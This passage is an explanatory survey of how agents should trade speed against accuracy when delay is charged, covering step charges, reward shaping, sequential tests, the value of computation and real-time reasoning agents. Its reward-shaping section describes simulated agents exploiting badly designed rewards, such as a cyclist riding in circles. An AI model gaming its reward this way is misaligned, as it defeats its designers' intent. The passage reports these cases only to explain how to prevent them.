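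The same charge can also reward giving up. If a watch lasts 100 minutes and the charge is 0.2 per minute, an agent that ends the watch after one minute avoids 19.8 in charges, so it would accept any loss smaller than 19.8 to do so. The designer can remove this incentive by charging for all the remaining minutes when the agent stops. Every plan then incurs a total charge of 20, but the agent no longer has any reason to finish a job quickly.

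### A grid world with two exits

The best-known illustration of these effects is another grid in Russell and Norvig's chapter. It has four columns and three rows, with one blocked square inside. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. The top right square is an exit worth +1, and the square just below it is an exit worth −1. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If it hits a wall, it stays put. Every step before an exit carries the same charge, and there is no discounting.

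The best policy, meaning the rule that gives the best move from every square, depends on the size of that charge:

| Charge per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Negative (a reward for staying) | Avoid both exits forever |
| Between 0 and 0.0221 | Take no risk of falling into the bad exit |
| 0.04 | Take the long way round when the short way passes the bad exit |
| 0.0850 to 0.4278 | Take the shortest route to the good exit, even past the bad one |
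| Above 1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even the bad one |

The chapter mentions six other best policies for various ranges of the charge, and leaves them as an exercise.

With a very small charge, the agent is so patient that it can look foolish. In the square to the left of the bad exit, it walks straight into the blocked square, because it can then slip only up or down and can't end up in the bad exit. Each attempt has a one-in-five chance of moving it, so it takes five attempts on average to get away. The delay is worthwhile because the charge for each step is so small.

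When the charge is between 0.0850 and 0.4278, the agent takes some risk to save time but does not ignore risk. Gao points out that, of two equally short routes from the start, the agent chooses the one with less risk of falling into the bad exit. Above 1.6284, the charge for a single extra step is almost as large as the difference of 2 between the exits, so the agent rushes out by whichever is nearer.

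This planner calculates its totals correctly, so waiting never gives it a false gain. Any charge above zero is enough to make it look for an exit, and the designer only has to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for saving time. The grid has no single correct answer. If a charge of 0.3 matches the real harm done by each step of delay, the agent is right to risk the bad exit. If the designer chose 0.3 only to stop the agent from delaying, the risk is an unintended side effect.

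Hahsler's *MDP*, which works through the same grid in code, shows how much an agent can lose by never finishing. With a charge of 0.04 per move, a randomly chosen policy failed to reach an exit in any of 1,000 runs from the start. The code stopped each run after 100 moves, with a score of −4. The best policy averaged about 0.74. The wandering agent would have done better to walk into the bad exit. This illustrates the upper limit on k, since the total charge for 100 moves exceeds the loss of 1 at that exit.

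Hahsler's version also doesn't charge for the move into an exit, so the total charge on every path that finishes is 0.04 lower than in the textbook. This raises the value of every square by the same 0.04, so the best move from each square doesn't change.

A deadline can have much the same effect as a larger charge. From the third square of the bottom row, Russell and Norvig's agent can go up past the bad exit or take the longer way round. It has time for the safer, longer route with 100 steps left, but with only three it has to go up to have any chance of reaching the good exit.

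A charge per step sets the balance between speed and risk only indirectly, so a designer may prefer to decide on that balance first. *Tiered Reward* (2022) does this for tasks in which an agent should reach good states and avoid bad ones. It first orders policies, favouring those that reach good states faster and with higher probability, and then proposes a family of rewards. The ordering is partial, so it does not rank every pair of policies.

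### Added rewards that don't change the best policy

All the charges so far can change which policy is best. Sometimes a designer doesn't want that, because the objective is already complete and includes the harm of inaction. But an agent that learns by trial and error may still take a very long time to discover what to do, so the designer may want to give it extra feedback along the way without changing what it ends up doing.

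Ng, Harada and Russell worked out in 1999 when this is possible, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent goes from state s to state s′, add

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward, where γ is the discount factor. Every policy that was best before is still best, and no other policy becomes best. This holds for any choice of potential. Without discounting, the result also assumes that every policy eventually ends the task.

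In the proof, the potential of each intermediate state cancels out, because the formula adds it when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves. The potentials still cancel under discounting, because the subtraction comes one step later and the γ in the formula applies the same extra discount to the addition. If the end state has a potential of zero, the discounted additions to the reward total −Φ(start) on any complete path.

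Klassen (2016), in slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, shows how other additions can go wrong. A bicycle loses 1 for every move and gets 100 at the goal. The designer then adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back still loses 1, so each trip forward and back earns 1, and the bicycle can collect more by riding back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the designer instead uses potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the route, they add 3 for a move forward and subtract 3 for a move back, so the round trip loses 2, as it would without any addition.

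This has happened in practice. Klassen quotes a 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

Some potentials can look just like a flat inaction charge. Suppose an agent is in a state with a potential of 10, the end state has a potential of zero, and γ is 0.99. If the agent stays where it is for one step, F is 9.9 − 10, or −0.1. But waiting doesn't change the discounted total of the additions. If the agent sets off now, they total −10 by the time it reaches the end. If it waits a step first, it loses 0.1 now and 9.9, after discounting, later, which also totals −10.

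For the same reason, a potential can't correct an agent like Howard's robot, which compares complete plans and gets one of the totals wrong. The potential adds the same amount to the totals for moving now and moving later, so the mistaken gain of e remains. A potential is useful for an agent that is still learning, because it provides feedback long before the agent reaches the goal. In one of the 1999 experiments, an agent crossed a grid with unreliable moves and a charge of 1 per step. The potential was the negative of a rough estimate of the steps remaining. The paper reports that potentials like this can substantially reduce learning time.

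Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that the condition is necessary. Any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by the same positive number, may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. A flat inaction charge is such a change whenever an action can end it, because the agent never has to give back what it saves by acting early. But if the objective leaves out the damage from a leak, the designer needs the best policy to change. No potential can change it, so the designer has to add the missing 3 a minute to the reward itself.

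## How long should an agent think when time is charged?

A charge on inaction also applies to the time an agent spends thinking. Suppose the valve agent takes a minute to get each new pressure reading and work out what it means. If a leak does 3 units of damage a minute and the agent puts the chance of a leak at 0.10, waiting for the reading adds an expected charge of 0.3. But the reading may prevent a needless closure, which carries a charge of 10, or a missed leak, which carries a charge of 90. The agent should wait only if it expects the reading to reduce those charges by more than 0.3.

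### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald worked on a version of this problem in the 1940s, for factory inspections in which every item tested costs money. In his sequential probability ratio test, the inspector either stops and decides after each observation or takes another, so the number of observations isn't fixed in advance.

To apply it to the valve, suppose each pressure reading is either low or normal. If there is a leak, two-thirds of readings are low. If the pipe is sound, one-third are. The agent then proceeds as follows:

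1. It starts from its current odds. A 0.10 chance of a leak means odds of 1 to 9.
2. After each reading, it multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that reading given a leak divided by its probability given a sound pipe. A low reading doubles the odds, and a normal reading halves them.
3. It closes the valve if the product of all the ratios so far has reached an upper bound, and decides to leave the valve open if the product has fallen to a lower bound. Otherwise it takes another reading.

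With bounds of 32 and 1/32, the agent stops when it has seen five more low readings than normal ones, or five more normal than low. The chance of a leak is then 0.78 in the first case and about 0.003 in the second. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives exact formulas for cases like this one. The agent makes the wrong decision 3.0 percent of the time, whether or not there is a leak, and takes 14.1 readings on average. If it took a fixed number of readings and went with the majority, it would need 23 to get its error rate below 5 percent. The sequential test is faster because it stops early when the first few readings agree.

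To choose the bounds, the designer can add the expected loss from errors to the expected charge for readings for each pair, then pick the pair with the lowest total. For simplicity, the figures here assume that the agent needs the same lead in either direction before it stops, though allowing different leads does slightly better. At a charge of 0.1 per reading, the best lead is five, with an expected total of 1.95. At a charge of 1, the best lead is one, so the agent acts on a single reading even though it will be wrong a third of the time. If the charge is above 3, the agent does best to decide without any reading, at an expected loss of 9.

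A charge chosen only to prevent stalling can lead to needless errors, as in the grid with two exits. If the designer charges 1 per reading when the true cost is 0.1, the agent's expected loss from errors is 6, compared with about 0.55 under a well-chosen charge.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test whose two error rates are no higher than the sequential probability ratio test's needs at least as many readings on average, both when the pipe leaks and when it is sound. As the MIT notes remark, this is stronger than one might expect. Such a test can't save readings on sound pipes even by taking more on leaking ones.

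The original proof relied on the test being certain to end, but its argument for that was circular. Skibinsky (1963), in *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, gives a version that isn't circular. As long as a leak affects the readings, the probability that the test is still running shrinks at least geometrically with the number of readings, so an agent that follows the test can't deliberate forever.

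The theorem assumes two exactly specified possibilities and independent readings, but a real leak may be large or small, and a faulty gauge may repeat the same error. If ten readings share one fault, an agent that treats them as independent will count the same evidence ten times and stop far too soon.

### The trade-off in continuous time

If evidence arrives continuously, the trade-off between errors and time has a simple formula. Let x be the running total of evidence, starting at zero. It drifts upwards at an average rate of 1 if the pipe leaks and downwards at the same rate if the pipe is sound, with random noise of size 1 added. The agent closes the valve when x reaches +z and decides to leave it open when x reaches −z. Psychologists use the same model, called drift-diffusion, to describe quick human choices.

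At the upper bound, the accumulated likelihood ratio is exp(2z). Because x moves continuously, it lands exactly on the bound and never jumps past it. The formula in the MIT notes for that case gives an error rate of

1 / (1 + exp(2z)).

The mean time follows from Wald's identity, by which the mean final position equals the drift multiplied by the mean time. If there is a leak, the final position is +z when the agent is right and −z when it is wrong, so the mean final position is z multiplied by (1 − 2 × error rate), which simplifies to z·tanh(z). The drift is 1, so this is also the mean time. By symmetry, the mean time is the same when the pipe is sound.

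In this calculation, a leak and a sound pipe are equally likely, and either kind of error adds 10 to the loss. The last two columns show the expected loss from errors plus the charge for time, at two rates per unit of time.

| Bound z | Error rate | Mean time | Total cost at a price of 0.1 | Total cost at a price of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.9% | 0.76 | 1.27 | 1.95 |
| 1.5 | 4.7% | 1.36 | 0.61 | 1.83 |
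| 2 | 1.8% | 1.93 | 0.37 | 2.11 |
| 3 | 0.25% | 2.99 | 0.32 | 3.01 |

Of these four bounds, 3 is best when the charge for time is low, and 1.5 is best when the charge is ten times as high. With a bound of 1.5, the agent decides in less than half the time it takes with a bound of 3, but makes 19 times as many errors.

The best bound of all satisfies

sinh(2z) + 2z = L / c,

where L is the loss from an error and c is the price of time. Only the ratio between them matters, so doubling both changes nothing. At a price of 0.1 the best bound is about 2.62, with an error rate of 0.5 percent. At a price of 1 it is about 1.34, with an error rate of 6.4 percent. When time is cheap, the best error rate is close to c/(2L), so it rises almost in proportion to the price. Thinking time changes much more slowly. Each tenfold cut in the price adds only a little over one unit of time, because the last few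 errors take a lot of evidence to remove.

Agents can learn this trade-off from experience. *Emergent mechanisms of evidence integration in recurrent neural networks* describes a small network trained to classify noisy stimuli, with a charge of 0, 0.005 or 0.01 for each extra observation. The network answered sooner when the charge was higher. Its accuracy fell only on the noisiest stimuli, where it also cut its observations most.

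### From observing to computing

An agent can also spend time thinking without observing anything new. The valve agent might simulate the pipe network, or a language model might reason at length before it answers. Such thinking can change which action looks best. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes the result as internal information, which an agent can value much as it would an outside report.

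Horvitz wrote about reasoning under limited resources in 1987, well before LookOut, and Russell and Wefald developed a formal theory in the early 1990s, centered on the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives their definition as the expected improvement in the decision from performing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. Stopping has a value of zero, so the agent should keep thinking while some computation has a positive value and act on its current best option when none does.

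Suppose an agent can take a pressure reading before deciding whether to close a valve. When the chance of a leak is 0.10, closing the valve and leaving it open both have an expected cost of 9. Taking one reading and acting on it reduces the expected cost to 6. If the reading takes two minutes at an expected cost of 0.3 a minute, its net value is 3 − 0.6 = 2.4, so the agent should take it. The agent should ignore time already spent. Even after an hour of thinking, it should take another minute if the expected benefit of that minute exceeds its cost, and otherwise stop.

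Computing this value exactly is usually intractable, because the agent would have to consider every sequence of thoughts that might follow. Estimating it also takes time. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes a common shortcut, which is to value each computation as if the agent had to stop thinking right after it.

The shortcut can make an agent stop too soon. Suppose the chance of a leak is 0.05, so the agent would leave the valve open. One low reading raises the chance only to 0.095, still below the action threshold of 0.10. Because no single reading can change the decision, a reading has no value under the shortcut, and the agent stops. But two low readings in a row would raise the chance to 0.17, and the agent would then close the valve. Planning for a possible second reading reduces the expected loss by about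 0.94, before charges. This takes 1.35 readings on average, because the agent stops if the first is normal. At 0.1 per reading, the average charge is about 0.14, well below the reduction in expected loss.

### Having an answer ready

The stopping rule is of little use if the agent has no answer until its computation finishes. In *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, Dean and Boddy (1988) considered a robot that has to classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. Objects arrive at irregular intervals, so the time available for each one varies. If the robot's method takes a fixed amount of time and the robot has less than that, it is left with the null action.

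Dean and Boddy's solution was a class of methods they called anytime algorithms. An anytime algorithm returns an answer whenever the robot interrupts it, and its answers improve predictably with more time. The robot can also suspend the algorithm and resume it later with almost no overhead. An agent charged for inaction therefore always has a usable action available, which removes one cause of paralysis.

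Many such algorithms have diminishing returns. Suppose an agent's expected loss from a poor plan starts at 10, and each minute of planning halves it. The first minute reduces the loss by 5, the second by 2.5, the third by 1.25 and the fourth by 0.625. If the penalty for delay is 1 per minute, the agent should plan for three minutes. If the penalty is 3 per minute, it should plan for one. The agent can safely stop before the first minute whose penalty exceeds the reduction in loss, because later minutes will reduce the loss even less. The two low pressure readings don't follow this pattern, because the second is valuable only after the first.

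Dean and Boddy describe a similar rule for a robot that only has to minimise its total time. The robot should stop planning when another second of thought would shorten the action by less than a second. When several objects need a response, it should give each slice of its time to the one where more thought would help most. They also point out that thinking longer can make a decision worse, because the world keeps changing while the robot thinks and its plan may depend on outdated observations.

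### When the bounds should fall

In Wald's test, the agent needs as much evidence to stop after a hundred readings as after one. This is the best policy when each further reading carries the same charge and is equally informative. A constant risk of losing the opportunity doesn't change this, because the agent faces the same risk however long it has already waited.

With a fixed deadline, the lead an agent needs before deciding shrinks as the deadline approaches. Suppose the valve agent normally waits for a lead of five readings in one direction, but must decide before a pump starts. With four readings left, a lead of four is enough. Even if all four point the other way, they only bring the agent back to the action threshold, where both options have the same expected cost, so they can't make the other option better. With three readings left, a lead of three is enough, and so on down to zero.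 A charge for each reading makes the required lead shrink sooner.

Bounds should also fall if some cases are nearly hopeless. A little evidence is enough when it is very clear, and when it is worthless the agent should guess at once, because waiting takes time and teaches it nothing. Cases in between deserve the most thought. Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Indecision by Changing the Decision Boundary*, explain that if an agent can't tell in advance which kind of case it has, and has watched for a long time without reaching a bound, the case is probably one of the hopeless ones. The agent should then accept weaker evidence and move on to the next decision, which may be easier. With a fixed bound, it could get stuck.

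The best bounds fall in only some mixtures of cases. If the hard cases are only moderately hard, they are worth more thought than the easy ones, and the best bounds may stay level or rise. *Time-varying decision boundaries* examined a wide range of mixtures and concluded that in many published experiments the best bounds may have been very close to flat. A designer may lose little by using fixed bounds, unless there is a deadline or a good chance that some cases can't be resolved.

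Tajima, Drugowitsch and Pouget (2016), in *Optimal policy for value-based decision-making*, found that bounds should fall over time in choices between options of uncertain value, such as two foods. A likely reason is that if a long comparison hasn't separated the options, they are probably about equally good, and choosing the wrong one would lose very little. Likewise, the longer Howard's stalled robot fails to find a difference between routes A and B, the less the choice is likely to matter and the more readily it should pick one.

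### What a minute is worth

So far the charge for time has come from the damage done while the agent waits. If the agent has a queue of decisions, spending longer on one also leaves less time for the rest. *Learning to maximize reward rate* compares time to a shopper's money, where spending more on a coat gets a better one but leaves less for everything else. The agent should therefore maximise its reward rate, the average reward it earns per unit of time.

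The highest possible reward rate, ρ, is also the right amount to charge an agent per unit of time. No policy can average more than ρ per unit of time. So if the agent is charged ρ for all its time, including the gaps between decisions, the best policy averages zero net reward and no policy averages more. An agent that chooses the policy with the highest average reward after this charge therefore chooses the one with the highest reward rate.

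In the drift-diffusion model, the value of time depends on the pace of work. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each correct decision and nothing for an error, then waits a fixed time before the next decision. The table gives the best of the four earlier bounds for each waiting time.

| Gap between decisions | Best bound z | Error rate | Reward per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 11.9% | 0.234 |
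| 10 | 1.5 | 4.7% | 0.084 |
| 30 | 2 | 1.8% | 0.031 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.25% | 0.0097 |

An agent should think longer when its opportunities to earn reward are further apart. An error then wastes a rare opportunity, while a little extra thought barely adds to the total time. When the next opportunity comes quickly, the same extra thought takes up a larger share of the total time, so the agent should decide fast and accept more errors.

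A designer can estimate this charge from the agent's own record, but it covers only the opportunities the agent gives up. If the valve agent could earn 0.5 a minute on other work and a possible leak has an expected loss of 0.3 a minute, the full charge is 0.8 a minute. If decisions arrive on a fixed timetable and the agent would otherwise sit idle until the next one, thinking longer takes nothing away from other work, so only the damage from delay should count.

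### How people trade speed for accuracy

Malhotra and colleagues tested this theory on 24 people, using a computer game whose best policy can be calculated exactly. Pacman stopped at a fork and could jump up or down, and one path held a reward of about 2 cents. An arrow appeared every 200 milliseconds, and players could watch as many as they liked before choosing. The games lasted four or five minutes, so slow players got fewer chances to earn. The next fork appeared three seconds after a correct choice and ten seconds after a wrong one.

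In easy games, each arrow had a 70 percent chance of pointing to the reward, and the best policy was a fixed bound. In difficult games, the arrows were right only half the time, so the best policy was to guess at once. Mixed games included both kinds of fork without showing which was which, and the best policy was a bound that fell over time. The researchers told players the probabilities and gave them practice. They recorded every arrow each player saw, so they could estimate the player's bounds directly.

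The researchers excluded two players who did no better than chance in the mixed games. As the theory predicts, the bound fell more steeply in the mixed games than in the easy ones for most of the other 22. The average difference was 16 degrees when the bound was plotted as evidence against the number of arrows. But players also lowered their bounds in the easy games, where a fixed bound would have earned more. In the difficult games they took about a second on average, long enough to see five worthless arrows.

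Malhotra and colleagues suggest that lowering the bound in easy games was a sensible precaution. Players lost very little by letting the bound fall slightly but would have lost much more by letting it rise, so a player unsure of the best setting was safer erring towards deciding too soon. This explanation also matters for artificial agents, which rarely know the exact penalty for taking time. If errors in one direction do much less harm, the designer can set the agent to err in that direction.

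The researchers repeated the comparison in four more experiments with a different display and various speeds. The bound again fell more steeply in mixed games in three of them, but in the fourth the difference was too small to be reliable. In a last experiment, they made the hard cases only moderately hard, so the best bound in mixed games rose slightly. Players' bounds there were roughly level, so players had adjusted in the right direction but not far enough.

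Other studies differ on how close people come to the best reward rate. *Tuning the speed-accuracy trade-off to maximize reward rate in multisensory decision-making* (Drugowitsch, DeAngelis and colleagues, 2015) found that people came near it when they combined information from several senses. *People are at least as good at optimizing reward rate* (Taylor, Brown and Evans, 2025) tested 341 people across three experiments in which they judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Every group was too cautious, waiting for more evidence than it should have, even those told to earn as many points per minute as possible. All the groups moved closer to the best policy with practice, though boredom or fatigue could also explain that. Taylor and colleagues suspect that people do well mainly in tasks where the best policy happens to be cautious.

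An agent may benefit from thinking longer while it is still learning. *Strategically managing learning during perceptual decision making* reports that rats learning a visual task responded more slowly than would have maximised their immediate reward. This helped them learn faster, and their total reward over the whole learning period was close to the maximum. Charging them for time based only on their current reward rate would have pushed them to answer sooner and learn less.

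## How can an agent avoid wasting time on deciding how long to think?

Working out whether another pressure reading is worth the delay also takes the valve agent time. If that takes half a minute and a possible leak is losing 0.3 a minute, making the estimate adds 0.15 to the loss. If the reading is obviously worth taking, the estimate wastes that time. Deciding whether to make the estimate would require another estimate, and so on without end, so at some point the agent has to follow a rule without first checking whether the rule is worth following.

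Russell and Subramanian point out in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than the agent's original problem. An agent that insisted on choosing perfectly would rarely act.

### Looking one step ahead

The rule that takes the least computation is the one-step shortcut, which values each computation as if it were the last. It can make an agent stop too soon, but *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves that it never makes an agent continue too long, since the best possible policy also continues whenever the shortcut does. The agent therefore only needs to check the shortcut when it calls for stopping. Stopping is right if the shortcut would also call for stopping in every situation that further thinking could lead to. The valve agent that put the chance of a leak at 0.05 failed this test, because after one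 low reading the shortcut would have called for another reading.

Hay and colleagues also show that the best policy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the charge for one computation. At a 0.10 chance of a leak, perfect information would save the valve agent its expected loss of 9. With a charge of 0.1 per reading, the limit is therefore 90 readings. This limit is loose, since waiting for a lead of five takes only about 14 readings on average.

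A single run can still go past the limit. If low and normal readings keep alternating, the agent stays near its starting odds, and the next reading is worth as much as the first. With a lead of five, the agent takes more than 90 readings in about one of every 10,000 decisions. By then it has spent more than perfect information was worth at the start, but it should ignore that and continue.

An agent can't avoid the problem by ranking its possible computations once and for all, either, because the value of a computation depends on the other options, including those whose value is already known. In an example from the same paper, option A is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, option B is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75, and option C has a known value. If C is worth 0, examining A raises the expected result from 1 to 1.25, while examining only B gains nothing, because the agent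 would choose B whatever it found. If C is worth 1, examining B raises the expected result to 1.375, which is more than examining A would.

### Deciding in advance

A designer can do most of this work before the agent has to make urgent decisions. *Learning to select computations* starts from two quantities that are fairly easy to calculate, the one-step estimate and the value of perfect information. The true value of a computation, before subtracting its cost, lies between them. For the valve agent at 0.05, they are 0 and 4.5. The method combines such quantities using adjustable weights, and tests different weights on practice problems to find which lead to the best decisions after subtracting the cost of thinking. Once the agent is at work, it only has to calculate a score for each computation.

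*When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to teach an agent when to plan and when to react immediately. The agent decides using a score for how uncertain its fast policy is. In tests on navigation and motion planning, it relied more on fast reactions as the fast policy improved. A learned rule like this is quick to apply, but it will probably be less reliable in situations unlike those in training.

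Russell and Subramanian take the idea of deciding in advance further. They would have designers stop asking for the best decision at each moment and ask for the best program that the machine can run. They call this bounded optimality. If M is the machine, E the range of situations it will face and V the average result, the designer wants

the program l, among all those that can run on M, with the highest V(l, M, E).

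The time a program spends thinking counts against it automatically. While the program is still working, the machine produces a null action, and if the world gets worse in the meantime, V falls. A chess program that finds the perfect move after its clock has run out gets a low score.

In simple cases, the designer can find the best program exactly, so the agent never has to consider how long to think. Suppose the valve agent has three methods of diagnosis, which take 1, 3 and 6 minutes and reduce its expected loss by 5, 7 and 8. If every minute carries the same charge c, the best program runs only the method with the largest reduction in loss after subtracting c times its running time. At a charge of 0.5 a minute, the net reductions are 4.5, 5.5 and 5, so the designer should install the three-minute method. At 2 a minute, the one-minute method is best.

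When the deadline is uncertain, an agent can do better by running several methods in order from quick to slow. Suppose there is no charge per minute, but the agent must act at some moment in the next ten minutes, with every moment equally likely, using the best method it has finished by then. Running only the three-minute method has an expected value of 4.9. Running the one-minute method first raises this to 5.7, because the agent is less likely to have to act before any method has finished. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail sorter that had to read each letter before the next arrived. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks did about 7 percent better than the best single network.

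Bounded optimality moves the search for a good program to a time when nobody is waiting for an answer, but the search still takes work. The designer also needs to know how good each method is, how long it takes and when deadlines are likely to fall. For something as complicated as chess, nobody can yet identify the best program.

### Buridan's Principle

Some choices have no guaranteed time limit even under the best program. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan’s Principle*, argues that nothing can make a discrete decision within a fixed time if the decision depends on an input with a continuous range of values. The name comes from the old story of an ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Lamport's version of the argument runs as follows:

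1. Put one bale at position 0 and the other at position 1. If the ass starts at a bale, it stays there.
2. Pick any time limit. Where the ass is at that time depends continuously on where it started, so its final position can't jump when the starting point shifts very slightly.
3. An ass that starts at 0 ends at 0, and one that starts at 1 ends at 1. Because there are no jumps, some starting points in between must leave the ass between the bales when the time runs out.
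4. The time limit could be anything, including long enough for the ass to starve.

The argument assumes only continuity, however the ass decides. Physicists generally expect continuity of any physical system, though Lamport admits that it is less clear for quantum mechanics.

Choosing a default action for unclear cases doesn't prevent indecision. If a driver at a railway crossing resolves to stop whenever he can't tell whether he has time to cross, he still has to decide whether he can tell, and some of those cases will be borderline too. Random noise doesn't help either, since it is as likely to push him into indecision as out of it. He could avoid the decision by always waiting for the train, but then he would wait even when the train was an hour away.

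A charge on inaction has the same limitation, because it only moves the borderline. If the valve agent's charge for a missed leak doubles, the hardest cases shift from those with a leak probability near 0.10 to those near 0.053.

A designer can make long indecision extremely rare. The same problem occurs in computers when an outside signal arrives just as the machine checks for it, which can leave a circuit at a voltage between those that represent 0 and 1. Lamport suspects that some early computers failed once or twice a week for this reason. Engineers now give the circuit a little more time, because the chance that it has not settled falls exponentially. If that chance halves every nanosecond, waiting 30 more nanoseconds reduces it by a factor of about a billion.

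Once a pressure reading is stored as a number, a program can compare it with a threshold in a fixed time, so Buridan's Principle poorly explains why a software agent stalls for minutes. Howard's robot stalls because of a planning mistake, and a default action or a deadline can deal with that almost every time.

Lamport also suggests making indecision harmless. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road may fail to choose left or right in time, but he can slow down as he gets closer and stop before he hits it. He might then sit there for a while, but that is much less likely and much less serious than a crash would have been if he had kept going. A flat inaction charge would discourage him from stopping. If an agent has a safe place to pause, the charge for pausing there shouldn't exceed the harm caused by the delay.

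### A charge for changing course

An agent can also save time by deciding less often. *When Waiting is not an Option* (Harb, Bacon and colleagues, 2017) studies agents that learn "options", which are courses of action lasting several steps, such as following a corridor to the next junction. Each option has its own rule for when to end. In theory, an agent needs to think hard only when an option ends and it has to choose another. But if there is no penalty for choosing, the agent loses nothing by ending an option early, since it can pick the same one again. In practice, the learned options shrank until each lasted a single step.

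Harb and colleagues added a deliberation cost, η, for each time an option ends. If an option continues with probability κ at each step and the discount factor is γ, its expected discounted length is

d = 1/(1 − γκ),

and the average charge per step is η/d. With η at 0.02, an option that always ends after one step is charged 0.02 a step. If it has a 0.9 chance of continuing and γ is 0.99, the charge is about 0.002. The agent therefore does better to hold on to an option unless another is better by more than η, which is much like Howard's margin for switching plans.

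They tested this on four Atari games. In Amidar, a maze game, the agent with the charge kept to one option along the corridors and changed at junctions. The scores with one version of the charge were:

| Charge η | Amidar | Asterix | Breakout | Hero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 1,950 | 395 | 2,625 |
| 0.01 | 535 | 4,700 | 421 | 19,805 |
| 0.02 | 880 | 5,400 | 430 | 20,100 |
| 0.03 | 854 | 3,000 | 363 | 13,490 |

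A moderate charge helped in all four games, and a larger one was worse. A second version, which also counted future charges when deciding whether to end an option, was more erratic, and the agent scored zero in Hero at this version's lowest setting. The table doesn't show how much scores would vary if training were repeated, so the best setting is uncertain. The experiment also used an earlier generation of agents, and the games paused while the agent chose its move. Harb and colleagues suggested that later work could measure the cost of deliberation by the opportunities an agent misses.

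### Thinking while acting

An agent that can act and think at the same time has less need to choose between them. Usually a fast policy handles each moment while a slower planner works out what to do next. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes a driving system that gets a similar result with one model. The model can always produce a valid path in a single pass, and it reasons in words first only if there is time.

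Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, tested this approach with language models in three games that keep running while the player thinks. The agent had to cross a busy road, steer a snake towards food that soon disappeared, or cook with a partner. They measured time in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one after another. The game advanced after every 32,000, 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens. If the agent hadn't chosen a move by then, it stood idle in the cooking game and kept going in the same direction in the other two.

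The fast agent used DeepSeek V3, which answers without long reasoning. The slow agent used DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length and then produces a plan of several moves. The combined agent, AgileThinker, ran both at once. Near the end of each step, V3 read the latest state of the game and whatever R1 had written so far, then chose a move. The table shows average scores at medium difficulty, where 1 is the best score any agent achieved.

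| Tokens per step | Fast | Slow | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The slow agent's performance fell sharply under time pressure because it followed plans for a situation that no longer existed. In one game it steered the snake into a wall because the snake had moved while the agent was reasoning. Limiting R1's reasoning to 4,000 tokens didn't solve the problem. R1 then averaged 0.01 because it usually reached the limit before choosing a move.

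Wen and colleagues describe the combined agent as consistently better, but their full results include exceptions. With plenty of time, the slow agent scored 0.96 on the snake game and the combined one 0.83. On the easy version of that game, the fast agent scored 0.77 and the combined one 0.69. Running two models also takes more computing power, though the combined agent still beat both others when its two models had to share a limited rate of output. Tests with a real clock gave similar results, but each step lasted six minutes, far longer than driving a car would allow.

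In AgileThinker, too, the designer rather than the agent decides how long to think, by setting how much of each step the fast model gets. The best setting was about 2,000 tokens in two of the games and 5,000 in the road-crossing game.

A slow planner is useful only if its advice is better than what the fast policy would do anyway. In *The Latent Bridge*, Li and Shi (2026) connected a fast model to one that took about 1.5 seconds to respond, in games that needed about 15 moves a second, so the fast model made more than 20 moves before the slow one answered. They compared passing the advice as text with passing it through a learned connection between the models. The learned connection helped only in games where the written advice already improved on the fast model alone. Sending advice both ways at once reduced the score by 96 percent in one game.

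In conversation, a quick first reply can make the wait for a fuller answer more pleasant without shortening it. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) reports that a voice assistant began responding about 67 percent sooner when a fast process produced the first reply while a slower one was still running. But the user may still need the slower answer before doing anything.

### Learning when to stop

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a single model to choose when to stop reasoning. They used Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in versions of Snake and Frogger, a game about crossing a road. The model could generate only 50 to 400 tokens between steps, a much tighter limit than in the earlier study. During training, the game kept moving while the model reasoned, new states appeared in the middle of its reasoning, and the pace gradually increased.

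If a car hit the frog while the model was still reasoning, the game ended and the model missed the reward for reaching the other side. The objective therefore already penalized inaction without a separate term for it.

The researchers separated failures caused by a bad move from failures that happened because the agent hadn't moved in time. These are the percentages for a Frogger task that the models had not trained on:

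| Training | Tokens per step | Won | Failed by acting | Failed by not acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 400 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 50.8 |
| Game waits for the model | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Fixed limit on reasoning | 400 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Fixed limit on reasoning | 50 | 24.2 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| Model learns when to stop | 400 | 94.6 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Model learns when to stop | 50 | 69.3 | 11.7 | 19.0 |

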